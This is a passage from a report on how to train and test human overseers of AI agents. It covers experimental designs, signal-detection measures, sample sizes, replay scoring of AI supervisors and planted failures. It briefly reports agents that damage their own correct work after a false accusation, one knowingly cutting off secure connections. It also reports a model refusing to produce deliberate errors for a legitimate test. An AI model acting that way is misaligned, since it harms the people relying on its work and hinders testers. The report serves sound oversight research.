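*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the details matter. In the experiment, 180 people identified distorted images with advice from an AI. Some got a bonus for any correct answer they gave without accepting the advice. Others could get this bonus only on images where the AI's confidence was low. The maximum pay was the same for everyone.

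| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus only when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Accepted it on images where the AI usually beats people | 73% | 30% | 52% |
| Correct overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct on images where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

The bonus on every image made people much more independent and slightly less accurate. Some chose to solve an image themselves, then entered the AI's answer to collect the bonus. The targeted bonus helped where people could improve on the AI, but the overall gain was only one percentage point, and people completed fewer images. Both bonuses made people reject advice more often, even where the AI was usually better. Paying overseers for each intervention would probably cause similar problems.

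Training is still useful under the economic argument, because the necessary bonus also depends on skill. If training doubles the share of errors a check catches, or halves the effort of checking, the bonus can be half as large. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon himself describes knowing when to step in as "an incredibly powerful skill". Some people also make the effort and still fail, like the Berlin students who opened every reading they needed and then accepted the wrong diagnosis.

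A company could use planted failures both to refresh overseers' training and to set their bonuses, which would give overseers practice and a reason to keep checking. But the bonuses would also give them a strong reason to learn how to tell planted failures from real ones.

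## How to measure whether the training worked

A company can easily show that it ran a course, but it needs an experiment to find out whether the course worked. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes the same choice for companies that must comply with the EU AI Act, which could either complete a checklist or test whether their overseers catch problems. According to the paper, a checklist may do little to reduce risk, but testing requires people with experience running user studies.

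### Four groups

Suppose a company randomly assigns its overseers to four groups. The failure exposure group does the twelve-run exercise with the database agent, including the three failures and the debriefing. The warning group reads a page that describes the same failures, the signs that revealed them and the right response. The faultless practice group supervises twelve runs in which the agent does everything correctly. The untrained group gets no course until the trial is over.

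| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Failure exposure and faultless practice | What failures and a debriefing add to practice at the controls |
| Failure exposure and warning | Whether the exercise achieves more than a page of text |
| Warning and no training | Whether the facts help by themselves |
| Faultless practice and no training | Whether knowing the screen helps, or a perfect agent teaches people not to check |

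The first two rows matter most. If the exposure group does better than the untrained group but no better than the warning group, the company should send everyone the page and save the staff time.

None of these comparisons completely isolates the experience of failure, because the exposure group learns facts that the faultless practice group doesn't and gets practice that the warning group doesn't. A company with enough people for only two groups could avoid this problem by copying Bahner and colleagues' spacecraft experiment. Everyone would get the warning and the same amount of practice, but only half would see the agent fail.

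### The first failure and the ones after it

The test should look like ordinary work and begin with a long series of runs without failures. The agent should then fail without warning. The most important outcome is whether the person stops it in time, because the spacecraft operators' training helped mainly with the first missed fault. Each person can face a first failure only once, so this outcome gives one yes-or-no result per person.

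The test then continues with more failures and many more sound runs to measure sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c). *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) recommends separating the two because accuracy and agreement with the AI can hide a shift in how much evidence people require.

Suppose the test has 60 runs, 10 of them failures. At the pace of the exercise, this would take about seven and a half hours, so the company would have to spread it over several sessions. Someone who catches all 10 failures has a hit rate of 100%, which makes d′ infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of failures, which gives 10.5 out of 11, or 95%. The false alarm rate is adjusted in the same way.

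Even then, one person's d′ is a rough estimate. For someone with a true hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 5%, the standard error would be about 0.5, nearly as large as the improvement from 1.9 to 2.5 that a very good course might produce. The average of a large group is much more precise, so the test can be used to compare courses but shouldn't be used to decide whether a particular person is fit to oversee an agent. Performance on one work task also predicts performance on another only weakly, according to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*.

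People will probably use a different criterion at work than in the test, because one failure in six runs is far more than they normally see. A gain in sensitivity (d′) is more likely to carry over, since sensitivity seems to depend much less on how common failures are. If the failing runs had longer logs than the sound ones, people might also appear to detect failures when they were only reacting to length. *Beyond Accuracy* links longer logs to more rejections of correct work by AI overseers.

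Producing the failures also takes care, because current models may refuse to fail on request. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes a commercial test of AI skills whose developers instructed a model to state a falsehood about the test materials. It refused all five times. The developers now use code to insert errors into the model's drafts. The model also detected two conflicting figures in its materials in all ten runs, so an overseer who pastes the log into a chatbot might catch a failure without understanding it. If overseers can use such tools at work, they should have them in the test, but the company should also run the chatbot alone to measure how much the person adds.

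### Was the intervention in time, and was it right?

Reaction time alone can mislead. Wang and colleagues point out that the time between when people see a problem and when it takes effect determines whether they can prevent harm or only respond to it. The useful measure is therefore the margin, which is how long before the last safe moment the person stopped the agent.

In run 7 of the exercise, the agent writes a faulty delete command at 3:40 and starts deleting at 5:00. A pause at 4:30 has a margin of 30 seconds. A pause at 5:20 has a margin of minus 20 seconds, and by then the agent has deleted about 40,000 bookings, including roughly 1,000 it never archived. A pause at 1:00 would have the largest margin of the three, but it should count as a needless stop because nothing was visibly wrong yet.

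People who never intervene have no intervention time to record. Leaving them out would make a group that missed most of the failures but reacted quickly to the rest look better than it was. The analysis should count them as not yet having intervened when the run ended, as medical studies do with patients who have not recovered by the end of the study.

The test should also record what the person did. In a correct intervention, the person identifies the fault, uses a control that really stops the agent, and leaves sound work intact.

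### What a false stop costs

A false stop may waste a few minutes, or it may ruin the job. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which AI agents completed a task correctly and then received a message blaming them for a later problem. Of the 14 models tested, the worst damaged its correct work in 60% of runs. In one case, a manager blamed a website's security certificate setting for an error, and the agent deleted the setting even though it recognised that this would cut off secure connections.

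The agents in those tasks had no way to check the accusation, so the figure doesn't show how often an overseer's mistaken objection would cause damage. But it is a good reason to record how people object, because pausing the agent and asking for its evidence is probably much safer than telling it that it has made a mistake.

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) found in *The Intervention Paradox* that even accurate warnings can do more harm than good. They trained a small AI critic to predict when an agent would fail. Given one failing and one successful run, it rated the failing run as riskier about 94% of the time. When the critic predicted a failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a set of research questions, one agent's success rate fell from 64% to 38.5% or lower, while another agent's hardly changed.

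Vasudev and colleagues use a simple rule for when interventions raise the number of successful jobs. If p is the share of jobs that would fail without intervention, r is the share of those that intervention rescues, and d is the share of good jobs that it spoils, then interventions help only if:

p > d ÷ (r + d)

If one job in 1,000 would fail and an overseer rescues 60% of those, the company will still end up with fewer successful jobs if the overseer spoils more than about 6 in every 10,000 good ones. This calculation treats every lost job as equally bad. If a failure did 100 times as much damage as a spoiled job, the overseer could spoil up to about 6% of good jobs before doing more harm than good. A trial should therefore measure how many good jobs people spoil, and the company should decide beforehand how much worse a deleted database is than an unfinished report.

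The critic could signal only that failure was likely. A person who tells the agent exactly what is wrong may spoil fewer jobs by intervening, but this needs to be measured.

### Which failures to test, and when

The test should include kinds of failure that the course didn't cover, because pilots and spacecraft operators mostly improved at the kinds they had practised. But a new kind might happen to be easy to spot. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed the silent defect 8% of the time in one task and 75% of the time in another. The researchers had not expected this difference from their pilot study.

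Half of the exposure group could practise with wrong actions and false reports of success, and the other half with unreported problems and work beyond the task. Everyone would then be tested on all four kinds of failure. Each kind would be familiar to some trainees and new to others, so its difficulty would affect the results for familiar and new failures equally.

Some people should take the test right after the course, others a week later and others after three months. The immediate test shows whether people learned anything, and the later ones show how much they keep and when they need a refresher. Each person should take only one of these tests, because the test is also a form of training, and someone who has already met a failure in the first test can't meet their first one three months later.

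If the company can run only one follow-up test, it should do so three months after training. Overseers may wait much longer than a few days for a real failure, so an effect that disappears within days would be of little use.

### Why ratings are a poor substitute

Asking people how confident they feel may be a poor way to measure whether the training worked, though it would be much easier. Confidence hardly distinguished success from failure in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. In the first round, participants who fixed a silent defect rated their confidence at 4.30 out of 5 on average, and those who missed it rated theirs at 4.12.

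Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only for comparing one person's checks with each other. The 16 participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. But participants who generally rated themselves higher did not check more than others, so the ratings couldn't show that a trained group checks more carefully than an untrained one. Eye movements and heart measurements were not reliable signs of good oversight either.

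Course satisfaction is an even weaker guide to performance. The emergency doctors, for example, loved their crisis course but showed no clear improvement. Satisfaction scores are still useful for finding out that a session was confusing or too long.

People who know the right answer don't always act on it. Airline pilots are supposed to abandon a landing and go around if their approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), they do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches. A written exam on when to go around would probably not have predicted how rarely they do it.

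### How many people the trial needs

For an outcome that is yes or no, such as stopping the first failure, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people who succeed in the two groups. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

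If 40% of people stop the first failure after practice without failures, and 60% do after practice with them, the trial needs n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.24) ÷ 0.04, or about 95 people per group. If practice with failures raises the share only to 50%, the effect is half as large and the trial needs roughly four times as many people, with n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.25) ÷ 0.01, or about 385 per group.

| Trial | People per group |
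|---|---|
| Improvement from 40% to 60% | 95 |
| The same, if a fifth of people drop out before the test | 119 |
| The same, with a stricter threshold because there are two main comparisons | 115 |
| The same, if whole teams of ten get the same training | about 138 |
| Improvement from 40% to 50% | 385 |

The figure for teams assumes that colleagues perform somewhat alike (a correlation of 0.05), so ten people from one team provide less information than ten from different teams. Assigning whole teams may still be worth the extra people, because otherwise trained overseers will tell their untrained colleagues about the exercise.

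With four groups of 95, the trial would need 380 people for one test date and 1,140 for all three. Few companies have that many overseers, so several would probably have to run the trial together. Planning for a benefit as large as in the spacecraft experiment, where misses of the first fault fell from 80% to 18%, would be unwise because small experiments that find an effect tend to exaggerate it. If the benefit were that large, fewer than ten people per group would be enough.

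### Replaying what would have happened

It is often hard to tell whether an intervention helped, because the agent might have corrected itself anyway. Counterfactual replay can score an intervention, just as it can test an explanation in a debriefing.

*ReplayRCA* (October 2026) scored AI supervisors this way as they watched agents work in its simulated online shop. The score compares five replays with the supervisor's action and five with the agent's original one:

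effect = success rate with the intervention − success rate without it

If the agent succeeds in four of five replays with the intervention and one of five without it, the effect is +60 percentage points. If it succeeds in three of five with the intervention and all five without it, the intervention harmed a run that was going well, and the effect is −40 percentage points.

Five AI supervisors watched the same 87 runs, 62 heading for failure and 25 for success, without being told which were which. The software consulted them before every irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, and they could intervene once per run. The last column shows the average effect over all 87 runs, with five points deducted for each intervention.

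| Supervisor | Intervened in failing runs | Intervened in sound runs | Effect on failing runs | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 2 of 25 | +45.5 | +29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | +43.5 | +27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 25 | +35.5 | +21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 8 of 25 | +32.9 | +19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | +30.6 | +18.1 |

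DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol have the same hit rate and the same false alarm rate, so they also have the same d′ and c. But DeepSeek's interventions raised the success rate by 13 points more than GPT-6.1 Sol's did. The two would have scored the same in a trial that measured only detection.

The difference may come from how the models intervened. GPT-6.1 Sol made the agent read something, such as an order or a policy, in 81% of its interventions in failing runs, compared with 41% to 48% for the others. It also tended to intervene earlier. These interventions left the important decision to the agent, which could then make the same mistake again. A human overseer who types "please check the policy" may have the same problem.

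False alarms did almost no damage here because the agents usually finished the job anyway. Vasudev and colleagues, however, found a 26-point loss, so a company can't assume either result for its own agent.

This method would need several changes before it could score people. Failures made up 71% of the runs, and a person would soon learn to object to everything, so most runs should contain no failure. The software also told supervisors when to look, an average of 17 times per run. An overseer who normally watches a moving log should have to notice the problem in real time, without that help.

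People also need more ways to intervene than the AI supervisors had, which could only replace one action with another and couldn't talk to the agent. A person should be able to pause the agent, ask it a question, send a correction or restore a file, and the replay would have to reproduce everything the person did. The person won't be there for the replays, so the replays measure the effect of one intervention rather than of continued supervision.

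The way *ReplayRCA* selected runs is also worth keeping. *ReplayRCA* used only failing runs in which the agent recovered by itself in at most 20% of replays, and sound runs in which it succeeded in at least 80%. Without such a filter, many of the scores would depend on luck. A company would also need to measure harm, because the shop's automatic check counts a missing email and a wrong refund as equal failures.

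Replay also needs many runs. *ReplayRCA* estimates that it takes about 84 failed runs to tell apart two AI models whose diagnosis scores differ by 10 points, and about 337 if they differ by 5. No overseer could diagnose that many in a test, so replay scores for people would also be useful mainly as group averages.

### Why not wait for real failures?

If an agent fails seriously once in 1,000 runs and an overseer supervises 20 runs a day, the overseer will see a serious failure once every 50 working days on average. More than a third of overseers would see none in that time. A company with ten overseers in each group would need almost two years to see 95 failures per group, and by then it would probably have replaced the agent.

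Some failures are much rarer than that. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its own coding agents over five months for signs of misaligned behaviour. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, and many of those came from deliberate tests. None triggered an alert of the highest severity. That is at most about one alert per 10,000 runs, so an overseer who reviews 20 runs a day would see at most about one every two years. Ordinary mistakes are surely more common, but they are less likely to be the ones a company most wants to prevent.

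A large company could collect enough real failures more quickly, but training might change how many failures people report, as it seemed to with shoulder dystocia.

### Planting failures at work

Planted failures avoid these problems because the company knows exactly when each one happened. If the company planted a failure in one of every 200 runs, an overseer who handles 20 runs a day would be tested about every two weeks. The company can also plant the same failures for trained and untrained people.

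The failure must not be able to do harm. Faking a request to approve a command, as Anthropic did in its experiment with paid testers, is fairly easy because the software can block the command whatever the person answers. A failure that develops over an hour is harder to fake on a live system and may have to take place on a copy of it.

An overseer's reaction to a planted failure can do harm too. Someone who believes an agent has corrupted the customer records may shut down the website or restore an old backup. The company should reveal the test as soon as the person responds, and should not plant failures during a real incident. But revealing a test also teaches the person something, even in the untrained group, so each person should get only one or two tests during the trial.

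The company should announce that tests will happen, limit who can see individual results, and promise that those results won't affect anyone's pay or job. Afterward, it should explain to overseers what was simulated. In Festor and colleagues' study, doctors gave written consent and learned at the end that the AI's advice had been made up, partly so that the experiment wouldn't distort their opinion of real systems.

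People who know about the tests will work differently. If everyone becomes more alert, both groups will catch more failures than usual, and the difference between them may shrink. Trained people might also do better only because they recognise the style of the exercises, so someone who didn't write the course should write the test failures. Word will spread after the first planted failure, which is a reason to use different failures and plant them close together.

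To check whether overseers worked differently because they expected a test, it is better to look at how they handled ordinary runs than to ask them afterwards whether they suspected one, since anyone who caught the failure is likely to say yes. If overseers start opening twice as many records in the week the tests are announced, the results are little evidence of how they work in a normal week.

The company can compare trained and untrained people at work by introducing the course team by team in random order, as in the Scottish childbirth trial. It should compare trained teams with teams still waiting for the course in the same month, because an update to the agent can suddenly change how it fails. It should also record when each team actually trained, which may differ from the schedule.

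Testing overseers with planted failures can show whether they catch more failures, but not whether customers suffer less harm. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by a reduction in the likelihood and severity of harm. To measure that, companies would have to count real harm per thousand agent tasks for years, and probably pool their figures.
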